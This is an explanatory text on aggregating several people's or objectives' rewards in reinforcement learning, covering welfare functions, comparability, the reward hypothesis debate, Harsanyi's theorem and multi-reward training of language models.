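Under ordinal level comparability and anonymity, the axioms permit any rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position in the order from worst-off to best-off. A planner could therefore maximise the welfare of the median person or the best-off person. Of these rules, only maximising the welfare of the worst-off person also satisfies the weak form of the Pigou-Dalton principle.

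**Cardinal non-comparability.** Here the three axioms permit only dictatorship, for the reason Sen found. The remedy is to weaken IIA so that the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on one fixed *benchmark* outcome **v**°, which is worse for everybody than the feasible alternatives. The function is then

(v₁ − v₁°)^c₁ × (v₂ − v₂°)^c₂ × …

Anonymity requires the exponents to be equal, but without it they can differ to reflect people's different entitlements. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, add that no benchmark is needed if each scale has a meaningful zero, all scores are positive and only the units are unknown.

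Under cardinal unit comparability, the result is a weighted sum, and anonymity makes the weights equal. Each person's scores can have a separate zero, because adding a constant to one person's scores adds the same amount to every outcome's total and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

**Cardinal full comparability.** The inequality term depends on how far each person's reward is from the average, and doubles when all those distances double. The GGF with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 is an example, because it equals the average minus a quarter of the gap between the villages' rewards. For plan D, that is 4.5 − 0.75 = 3.75.

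Even full comparability limits how a planner can judge inequality. Roberts gives the example of a planner who considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. Stretching or shrinking everyone's scale around 10 must not change that verdict, so the planner must also consider (10, 10) as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). The planner therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens. Nor can the planner treat a poor society differently from a rich one, since adding a constant to everyone's score must not change the ranking.

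Some popular functions need more than this. The power mean with p = 1/2 selects D for the van, but it selects A or B if both villages' scores rise by ten under every plan. Using it therefore requires scores whose zero has a real meaning, such as no service at all. Roberts calls this *ratio-scale comparability*.

The choice of comparability level is partly a matter of fact and partly a moral judgement. Shilov and colleagues give the example of long-distance and short-distance commuters who share a road. A planner could treat their delays as fully comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. Another could decline to compare the delays, arguing that the long-distance commuters chose larger homes over shorter journeys. Hall and colleagues treated waiting time as fully comparable in their bus simulation.

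The level of comparability also limits what a researcher can say about the results. Shilov and colleagues show that under unit or full comparability, only ratios of differences in welfare are meaningful. The sum is 6 for plan E, 8 for C and 9 for D, so moving from E to D is 1.5 times as large an improvement as moving from E to C. But saying that D is 12.5% better than C isn't meaningful, because moving the zero of one village's scale changes the percentage. Under non-comparability, percentage comparisons of the Nash product are meaningful if the benchmark stays fixed. The product is 18 for D and 16 for C, so D is 12.5% better by that measure.

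### Changing the van's scales

Suppose a clerk records the second village's service in units one-tenth the size, so the second number in each plan becomes ten times larger. The five plans are now A (10, 0), B (0, 100), C (4, 40), D (6, 30) and E (3, 30). The table shows the best plan under each function after this and two other changes.

| Change | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
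| None | A or B | C | D |
| Second village's scores × 10 | B | D | D |
| Second village's scores + 5 | A or B | D | A, or D if the benchmark also moves |
| Square root of every score | D | C | D |

The sum switches to B because it counts a point for either village equally, and the second village now has more points to gain. The minimum switches from C to D because the first village now has the lower score under every plan except A, so maximising the minimum mostly means raising the first village's score. The GGF with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 is meant to favour the worse-off village, but it switches from C to B, which leaves the first village with nothing.

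Every plan's Nash product becomes ten times larger, so D still ranks first. This is also why Fan and colleagues' Nash agent gathered much the same mix of gold, gems and swords after the reward for swords increased.

Whether this stability is good depends on why the numbers changed. If a clerk changed the units, the plan should stay the same. But if the van starts carrying medicine to the second village, and each delivery there really does ten times as much good, maximizing the Nash product still gives the same plan. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) describes a similar case, in which several electric cars share a limited power supply and one car's costs are multiplied by three because it needs to charge more urgently. Under non-comparability, this must not affect who gets the power. It should under unit comparability, and whether that is desirable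 depends on whether the factor of three is accurate.

Their paper also criticises the common practice of sharing scarce capacity by charging everybody the same price. Each car's response to the price depends on how its costs are scaled, so the method implicitly assumes unit comparability. Engineers often call it fair because nobody pays a special rate.

**Moving the benchmark.** The Nash product avoids comparing units by multiplying each person's gain over a benchmark, but somebody still has to choose the benchmark. So far the van example has used (0, 0), or no service for either village. Suppose instead that a neighbouring depot would give the second village two points of service if the van stopped running, so the benchmark is (0, 2). The gains are then (4, 2) under C and (6, 1) under D, with products of 8 and 6, so the best plan changes from D to C. Plan A is ruled out because it leaves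 the second village worse off than the benchmark.

With a benchmark of (0, b), the products are 4(4 − b) for C and 6(3 − b) for D, so C wins when b is above 1. C still wins if we multiply both the second village's scores and its benchmark by ten. The method therefore doesn't require us to compare the villages' units, but we do have to judge what each village can claim as its starting point.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) defends this as a way to make trade-offs between people using only each person's improvement relative to the benchmark. In bargaining theory, the benchmark is what each side gets if talks fail, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls the *disagreement value*. For commuters, Shilov and colleagues use the traffic that would arise without any control as the benchmark,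 which protects whatever advantages people already have. For farmers who share irrigation water, they use receiving no water, which ignores those advantages.

The irrigation example shows how much a planner can do without knowing anybody's benefits. Suppose farmer i gets a benefit of qᵢxᵢ from an amount of water xᵢ, where the planner does not know qᵢ, and holds water rights cᵢ. The planner maximises

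(q₁x₁)^c₁ × (q₂x₂)^c₂ × …

The unknown q's multiply every allocation's score by the same constant, so they don't affect which allocation is chosen. The solution divides the water in proportion to the rights. If two farmers have rights of 2 and 1 and there are 300 units of water, they get 200 and 100 units, however productive their land is. Many irrigation districts already divide water this way.

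Another common remedy for unknown units is range normalisation, which divides each person's scores by the range they cover before adding them up. For the original five plans, both ranges are 10, so plan A scores 1.0 and plan D scores 0.9. Suppose roadworks then reduce the second village's service under plan B from 10 to 6. The second village's range shrinks to 6, which raises D's score to 6/10 + 3/6 = 1.1 and leaves A's at 1.0, so the ranking of A and D reverses although neither plan has changed.

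This violates IIA. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that it invites manipulation. If the dispatcher would have broken the tie between A and B in favour of A, the second village could have falsely scored B at 6 and received plan D instead of nothing. A Nash benchmark also brings in a third outcome, but the designers fix it openly in advance, whereas a range depends on which extreme plans are on the list.

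### A dial for every resident

Reinforcement learning researchers met these problems early. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton (2000) imagined a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident has a dial for rewarding the system. A resident who habitually gives rewards twice as large as another's should not get twice the control over the television. Shelton therefore called the rewards incomparable across users and looked for something else to equalise.

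That something was influence. Each user, or *source* of reward, gets one unit of voting effort to spread over the situations the agent can observe. If αₛ(x) is the effort that source s spends on observation x, and vₛ(x, a) is the share of its vote there that goes to action a, the agent's policy is

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x)vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

The agent uses experience to estimate which policies each source prefers, then votes on each source's behalf. It adjusts the votes until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where each source's payoff is its estimated return.

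In one test, an agent moved around two loops that met at a central state. One source rewarded completing the left loop, and the other rewarded completing the right. Both sources put most of their effort into the central state, where they disagreed. The agent learned to pick a loop at random there and then complete it quickly. If the rewards had been added up, the agent would have had no reason to leave whichever loop it tried first. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies would have been worse still, because the agent would have moved back and forth near the centre.

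In another test, an agent delivered cargo to several receivers, each a separate source of reward. When one receiver left, the agent changed its policy without further learning, because it had stored each receiver's preferences separately. A single combined reward would have lost that information.

Giving people equal influence is different from making their welfare equal or as high as possible, because a resident who hardly cares what is on has as much voting power as one who cares a great deal. Equal influence may suit a shared living room, but it would be a poor way to divide medicine.

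### Cobot

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues tried the approach on real people. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chatted in virtual rooms. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the subject, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild criticism.

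The researchers trained a separate policy for each user and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies of the users present. They expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest and did not want those users to dominate. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while "User M" gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total.

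User M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose them 99% of the time. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M was in the room and returned to a more even mixture when User M left. If the researchers had added all the feedback into one reward, User M's taste would probably have affected what Cobot did for everyone else as well. For most users, though, Cobot learned almost no preferences, because they gave so little feedback.

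The average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was learning what its most active users wanted. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to people getting bored with behaviour they had once enjoyed, and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. A user who gave less reward in September than in June might therefore have been happier, so the rewards were unreliable for comparing even one person's welfare over time, and using them to compare different people's welfare would have been harder still.

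### Misreported rewards

Users who know that their rewards train an agent will try to steer it, as Shelton noted. What they can gain depends on the welfare function. If the dispatcher maximises the sum of the scores that the villages report, the second village can multiply its scores by ten and get plan B. If the dispatcher maximises the minimum, the same exaggeration makes the second village look well off, so the dispatcher switches from C to D and the village gets three points of service instead of four. Under the Nash product, the exaggeration doesn't change the dispatcher's choice.

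According to Hall, Nax and Bolognani, methods that assume more comparability are generally more sensitive to misreported costs, which is an argument for assuming little. But ignoring units prevents only one kind of misreporting. Under the Nash product, the second village can report a score of 2 for plan D instead of 3. D's product then falls from 18 to 12, C wins with 16, and the second village gets four points instead of three. It could also exaggerate its fallback. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that a Nash bargaining rule for assigning items is open to profitable misreporting even when people can only value each item at 0 or 1.

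Shelton argued that the voting equilibrium ensures that no source can do better by "lying" about its reward. But the equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one vote while the others stay fixed. A resident who turns the dial dishonestly changes the preferences that the agent infers, and the agent then recalculates everybody's votes, so the resident could still gain.

A more direct reply is to measure something, such as parcels delivered or power accepted by the grid, instead of asking people. Hall and colleagues note that people cannot misreport a measured *proxy* for their welfare, and that regulated services often have to rely on verifiable criteria anyway. But the proxy may not track what people actually gain. Hall and colleagues call a proxy *consistent* if it ranks outcomes as people's true welfare would, for every welfare function that the assumed level of comparability permits.

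Consistency is easier to achieve under non-comparability. The proxy's gains over the benchmark must satisfy

proxy gainᵢ = λᵢ × (true gainᵢ)^α

where each person may have a different λᵢ, but α must be the same for all. Suppose the van's scores count parcels. If a parcel is worth ten times as much in the second village as in the first, the Nash product of parcels still ranks the plans correctly, whereas the sum does not. But suppose that the second village's benefit is proportional to its parcels, while the first village's grows only with the square root. The true products are 2 × 4 = 8 for plan C and about 2.45 × 3 = 7.35 for plan D, so C is better, although a count of parcels selects D.

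The benchmark can also help when a grid operator has to limit the output of solar panels without knowing how much each household values the power it uses at home. Once a household starts exporting power, each further unit brings it a steady financial gain. Hall and colleagues therefore suggest setting the benchmark at zero exports, so the operator needs to measure only exported power. This works as long as every household exports something.

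If a proxy is not consistent, Shilov and colleagues recommend that designers assume less comparability, choose another benchmark or find a better proxy. They also apply the procedure in reverse, starting with the objective. A designer who wants to maximise a sum has to justify comparing people's gains, which may mean collecting more information about people, modelling their costs more accurately or designing a mechanism that is safe from manipulation.

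## Whether one scalar reward can replace the vector

The vector of rewards may seem unnecessary if a designer can justify adding up people's gains, or if an owner can say how many points of speed make up for one point of energy saving. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the more general *reward hypothesis* that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number, which the agent receives as its reward.

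The hypothesis doesn't deny that people have several objectives. According to Roijers and colleagues, it implies that a modeller can always turn a MOMDP into an ordinary MDP in two steps:

1. Choose a scalarization function f, which turns each value vector into a number.
2. Find a single reward whose expected sum equals f(**V**(π)) for every policy π.

The first step requires somebody to state a preference. The second is a mathematical problem, which is easy if f is a weighted sum because the modeller can apply the weights to each reward. If f is the minimum, the problem may have no solution. Suppose the dispatcher assigns one number to each van plan. Plans A and B both have a minimum of 0, so they need the same number, and a coin toss between them then has that expected reward too. But the minimum of the coin toss's expected service is 5, so under f it is better than either plan.

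If the dispatcher must name one plan, scalar rewards of 0, 0, 4, 3 and 3 for plans A to E give exactly the same ranking as the minimum. Whether a suitable scalar reward exists can therefore depend on which policies it has to rank.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They imagined an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a company. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They also regarded multiobjective learning as a special case and expected a solution to the general problem to cover it.

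Sutton co-wrote the paper. Twelve researchers replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They reversed the argument about generality by pointing out that a scalar reward is a vector with one entry. This alone does little to show that vectors are needed, because they would add no expressive power if every vector problem could be converted to a scalar one.

Their stronger point is that some preferences cannot be converted into a scalar reward. A weighted sum cannot select certain compromises, such as plan C, and a single number cannot represent every lexicographic ranking. Suppose the dispatcher ranks policies lexicographically, with the first village's service as the top priority. For the five plans, weights of 100 and 1 reproduce this ranking. But if the dispatcher may also randomise, two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount in the first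 village's expected service, so no finite weight is large enough for all such pairs.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and they need to respond faster to pain than to hunger. Parts of the brain may put these on a common scale, but their relative weights vary, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence against a scalar reward than it seems, because the state can include hunger, and a single reward can then be higher for food when the animal is hungry.

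The reply also gives design reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that receives only a combined reward can't readily adapt when its user's priorities change or explain which objective it sacrificed. An agent with separate objectives could recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The controller could ask a responsible person what to do, or shut down safely if it couldn't reach one.

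The critics worried about the pebble collector because an agent that pursues one simple goal without limit may do great harm. A vector doesn't remove that danger, since designers can forget to include safety in a vector as easily as in a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system, but they argue that people can inspect and revise a trade-off more easily if the agent keeps the objectives separate.

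Silver and colleagues must therefore assume that a suitable additive reward exists for every goal that matters. The critics' argument from expressiveness depends on some legitimate goals having no such reward, but their practical arguments would still apply if every goal had one.

### Five axioms for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the required reward exists. They start from preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries among histories. Their axioms are:

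- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If X ranks no lower than Y and Y ranks no lower than Z, then X ranks no lower than Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
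- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms, those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries. A modeller can then define the reward for a step as the increase in u that it causes. This reward may depend on the whole history, and an agent may not have enough memory to compute it. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five hold if and only if some reward reproduces the preferences while depending only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

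The axioms show where different multiobjective rankings fail.

| Ranking | Axiom it breaks | Would adding memory to the state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance alone | Completeness | No |
| Lexicographic order of average returns | Continuity | No |
| Best average on one objective, with a required average on another | Independence and continuity | No |
| Minimum of the average returns (SER) | Independence | No |
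| Average of each run's minimum (ESR) | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if the state includes the rewards so far |

Completeness allows someone to rank two options as equal, but not to leave them unranked. A patient who can't say whether comfort or a longer life matters more isn't necessarily saying that the two are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

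The van example shows how independence can fail. Suppose the dispatcher maximises the first village's average service, provided that the second village gets at least three points on average. Plan D, at (6, 3), meets the requirement and plan A, at (10, 0), does not, so D is better. An equal mixture of D and plan B averages (3, 6.5), and an equal mixture of A and B averages (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one with A is better for the first village, so the ranking reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to explain why such constrained problems don't fit the hypothesis.

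Memory solves a different problem, in which the right reward depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the van makes a morning trip and an evening trip, each to one village, and the dispatcher wants each village served once, in either order. Let e₁ and e₂ be the rewards for serving village 1 and village 2 in the evening. Then e₂ must be larger than e₁ if village 1 got the morning trip, and smaller if village 2 did. No fixed pair of numbers meets both conditions, but a reward that depends on the morning's destination does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives an abstract example with this structure and efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does.

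Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied objectives that rank policies by their value vectors. They proved that if a single reward, with the same states and discount factor, ranks all policies as the objective does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No such reward can reproduce a ranking by the minimum entry, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same entry is the lowest under every policy. The same is true, outside special cases, of lexicographic rankings, rankings by the number of targets met, and constrained objectives.

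The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic stationary policy. The reward could be 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, but a designer who can write that reward already knows the solution. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

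An earlier version of their work is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, while Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis. The theorems are compatible, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a preference that breaks one of the axioms still counts as a goal. A town that insists on a minimum average service for every village has such a preference, and it seems to count as a goal.

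Once the modeller has chosen a ranking, the table shows whether using a scalar reward is impossible or merely inconvenient. No additive reward can reproduce the minimum of average returns for all policies, however much the agent remembers, because randomising between two policies averages their expected rewards. The larger state space that ESR requires and weights that the owner has not yet stated are only inconveniences.

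### Harsanyi's theorem

An owner whose preferences break one of the axioms can defend them as a matter of taste. When the entries are people's welfare, there is an argument that the group's ranking ought to be a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for policies. The premises are:

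1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is *Pareto indifference*.
4. Everyone's preferences, and the group's, use the same probabilities.

The conclusion is that the group's value for any lottery is

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where c and the weights are constants. A short argument shows why. By the third premise, lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities have the same value for the group, so the group's value is a function W of the vector **v** of those utilities. By the other premises, mixing two lotteries averages both the vectors and the group's values:

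W(p**v** + (1 − p)**v**′) = pW(**v**) + (1 − p)W(**v**′)

A function that obeys this rule for all mixtures is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The weights need not be equal or even positive. To make them positive, we must also assume that the group prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Equal weights require equal treatment and a way to compare units of welfare between people.

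A weighted sum of utilities becomes a scalar reward for the original MDP only if each person's utility is the discounted sum of their own rewards and everybody has the same discount factor. If each village's utility is the logarithm of its total service, the sum of the villages' utilities still fits the theorem, but the reward for each step depends on how much service each village has already received.

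If each village's utility equals its service, taking the minimum violates a different premise depending on when the dispatcher applies it. Under SER, it violates the second premise because it ranks the coin toss between A and B above both plans. Under ESR, it violates Pareto indifference. Each village is indifferent between the coin toss and a lottery with equal chances of giving both villages ten points or giving both nothing. But the average minimum is 0 for the coin toss and 5 for the lottery, so the dispatcher prefers the lottery.

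### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose society is indifferent between plan A and plan B because they differ only in which village gets the service. Independence then requires society to be indifferent between plan A and a fair coin toss between the two plans. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the village left out of plan A a fair chance. He accepted independence for one person's choices but not for society's.

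A utilitarian who weights the villages equally can toss the coin to break the tie, but cannot count the fairness of doing so as an advantage. If plan A gave the first village 10.1 points instead of 10, its total would be 10.1, while the expected total from the coin toss would be 10.05. The utilitarian would then have to choose A, however small the difference.

Utilitarians usually reply that a lottery has no value beyond what it does for people. Once the coin has landed on A, the second village has no service, just as it would if the dispatcher had picked A. Pitis describes independence as the principle that alternatives which did not happen are irrelevant. Anyone who rejects this principle has to explain why the dispatcher shouldn't toss again after the coin lands on A, since another toss would still look fairer than A. One can answer that the second village has already had its chance, but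 that makes the right decision depend on the past.

If people do care about having had a fair chance, the utilitarian can count that as part of their welfare. Suppose a fair procedure adds one point to each village's welfare. The coin toss then leads to (11, 1) or (1, 11), and the total of 12 beats plan A's total of 10. The theorem still holds, and a scalar reward is possible as long as the state records how the dispatcher chose the plan.

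The reply is convincing where unfairness makes people feel worse. It doesn't address the view that the second village has a claim to a chance even if nobody there ever learns how the dispatcher decided. Adding a point for fairness whenever the theorem gives an unwelcome result would also mean that independence rules out little. Pitis notes that people often consider what might have happened when they judge a course of events, and so doubts that preferences over histories obey independence without further assumptions.

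### Different discount factors

Even people who accept a sum can run into trouble if some are more patient than others. Pitis illustrates this with one person's two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the totals from today's point of view are:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
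| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates the sum tomorrow with the same weights, it will put off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The cause is that the original sum gives tomorrow's values different weights. If γᵢ is the discount factor for objective i, today's total is

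Σ wᵢ(rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ), where Vᵢ is the value from tomorrow onwards.

To follow through on today's plan, the agent must therefore use the weight wᵢγᵢ tomorrow. In the example, the weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing for another day is then worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

The same calculation applies to two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. If they start with equal weights, the patient person's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step. After four steps it is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5.

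Pitis proved that, when discount factors may differ, no ranking that ignores the past can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference and *dynamic consistency*, which requires that tomorrow's preferences agree with today's plan. The proof also assumes that the method of combining preferences works for all individual preferences and that everybody's preferences can make a difference. The conditions are compatible if the weights may depend on the past, and the agent then needs to store only one extra number per objective. If the discount factors are fixed, it only needs to keep track of time. A scalar reward therefore still exists, but only if the state is enlarged to include this information.

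Whether the agent should follow the first day's plan is a separate question. If the steps are generations, dynamic consistency lets the first generation's preferences govern all the later ones. Pitis suggests a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the new weights mix the updated weights with the current generation's own. In one test, the agent's preference shifts over ten steps from constant play to playing once every ten steps. Judged by the first day's preferences, committing fully to the first day's plan, which is to play for one day and then work forever, is worth 3.200. Ignoring the past entirely is worth 2.635. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105.

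*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* deals with the computation. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, with no other income that year, and then earn $6 million each a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Compared with never expanding, waiting k years and then expanding changes the total of their discounted payoffs, in millions, by

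2(2/3)ᵏ − 2.5(1/3)ᵏ

The first term is Alice's gain and the second is Bob's loss. The total change is −0.5 for expanding at once, 0.5 after one year, 0.61 after two and 0.5 after three. The best plan is to wait two years, although Alice would rather expand at once and Bob would rather never expand.

An agent without a clock can't carry out this plan, because the hotel is in the same state every year until it expands. Never expanding has a total value of 13.5. An agent that expands with probability 1/4 each year gets about 13.67, and waiting exactly two years gets 14.11. (The paper attaches the probability of 1/4 to staying put, but only the reverse gives its figure of 13.67.)

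The general algorithm works because impatient people's stakes in the distant future shrink fastest. From some step onwards, the best policy is the one that the most patient person prefers, with ties broken by the next most patient. The algorithm finds that policy and then works backwards through the earlier steps. It takes polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. In one small example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps before the long-term policy takes over. If the policy can't depend on the time step, deciding whether any policy can reach a given total is *NP-hard*, even for two people with identical rewards, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

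### Different beliefs

People also often fail to meet the last of Harsanyi's premises, shared probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two people, Alice and Bob, who jointly own a robot and disagree about what it will observe. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob believes the reverse, and each knows what the other believes.

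If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot match it. With equal weights, for example, it splits the cake whatever colour it sees.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot sees red, to which Alice gave probability 0.9 and Bob 0.1. After rescaling, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. If the robot makes a second, separate observation to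 which they again gave 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of their weights becomes 81 to 1. When both have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

The rule resembles the way a rational observer updates beliefs, and Critch used this resemblance in the proof. The policy is optimal for a single imaginary problem in which a hidden coin toss decides at the start whether Alice is right about the world and her utility counts, or Bob is right and his does. A scalar reward therefore exists here too, but it depends on the outcome of this imaginary toss. If people also differ in patience, the two corrections multiply, so person i's weight after t steps is proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ times the probability that person assigned to the observations so far.

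Shifting weights make sense as the terms of a bet between two owners who might otherwise refuse to share a robot. They are harder to defend for a public service, where a village would lose influence over the van because it had misjudged the weather. Alice and Bob also both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the sensors. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet yields a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake yields 40.

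Pitis suggests using one set of probabilities for everyone, such as the agent's own. With equal weights, the robot would then split the cake. Using one set of probabilities restores Harsanyi's fourth premise and keeps the weights fixed, but both owners, given their own beliefs, consider splitting the cake worse than the bet.

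## Language models trained on several rewards

Chatbot developers have no figures for how much an answer is worth to people, so they infer rewards from people's choices between answers. Those choices can reflect several criteria, several people's tastes, or both.

The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in detail. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, the *reference model*. It writes two answers to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability

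σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, this is a one-step MDP.

### Several criteria

A developer who wants answers to be helpful, harmless and funny can train one reward model for each quality. In the usual formulation, which *Meta-Aligner* (2026) follows, each answer gets a vector of scores, and a weighted sum turns the vector into one number. If all the weights are positive, the best model for them is Pareto-optimal. However, as in other outer-loop methods, each new set of weights requires another training run, here with a far larger network.

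Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoided most of these runs by averaging the parameters of trained models. With two rewards, the method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the same instruction-following model.
2. Train one copy on the first reward and the other on the second, which gives two lists of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂.
3. Blend the lists into λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. If a parameter is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, it is 0.5 in the blend with λ = 0.25.
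4. Try several values of λ on sample prompts and keep the one that suits the user best.

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so it is not obvious that a blend should work. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that a blend scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the two models' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. If the models score (8, 2) and (2, 8), an equal blend should score at least 5 on both. The second is that the blends cover the Pareto front. Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting point, which keeps the two models close together. The first fails for networks trained from scratch.

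In one test, researchers trained LLaMA-7b, a small language model, to summarise texts, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The blends, which needed only two training runs, did about as well as a series of models trained separately on different weightings of the two rewards. The researchers measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. For news articles, the area was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separate models. For Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186 respectively.

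There are other ways to cover many weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the weights as input, and *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) builds a small portfolio of models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, learn directly from the comparisons, without reward models. They point out that training on a weighted sum of losses can miss adjustments that would improve every objective at once. On summarisation and safety tasks, their method achieved better trade-offs than earlier multiobjective methods with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

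With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of danger. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI avoided this when it trained GPT-5. One reward model scores an answer's helpfulness to the user and another scores its compliance with the company's safety policy, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product of the two scores. The table uses invented scores to compare this product with a weighted sum for four possible answers to a request that could have dangerous uses.

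| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Weighted sum (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Refusal with safer suggestions | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The weighted sum favours the full instructions, while the product gives them a reward of zero. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the product acts as a strict constraint only on severe violations. A minor violation can still increase the product if it adds enough helpfulness, as the borderline detail does here.

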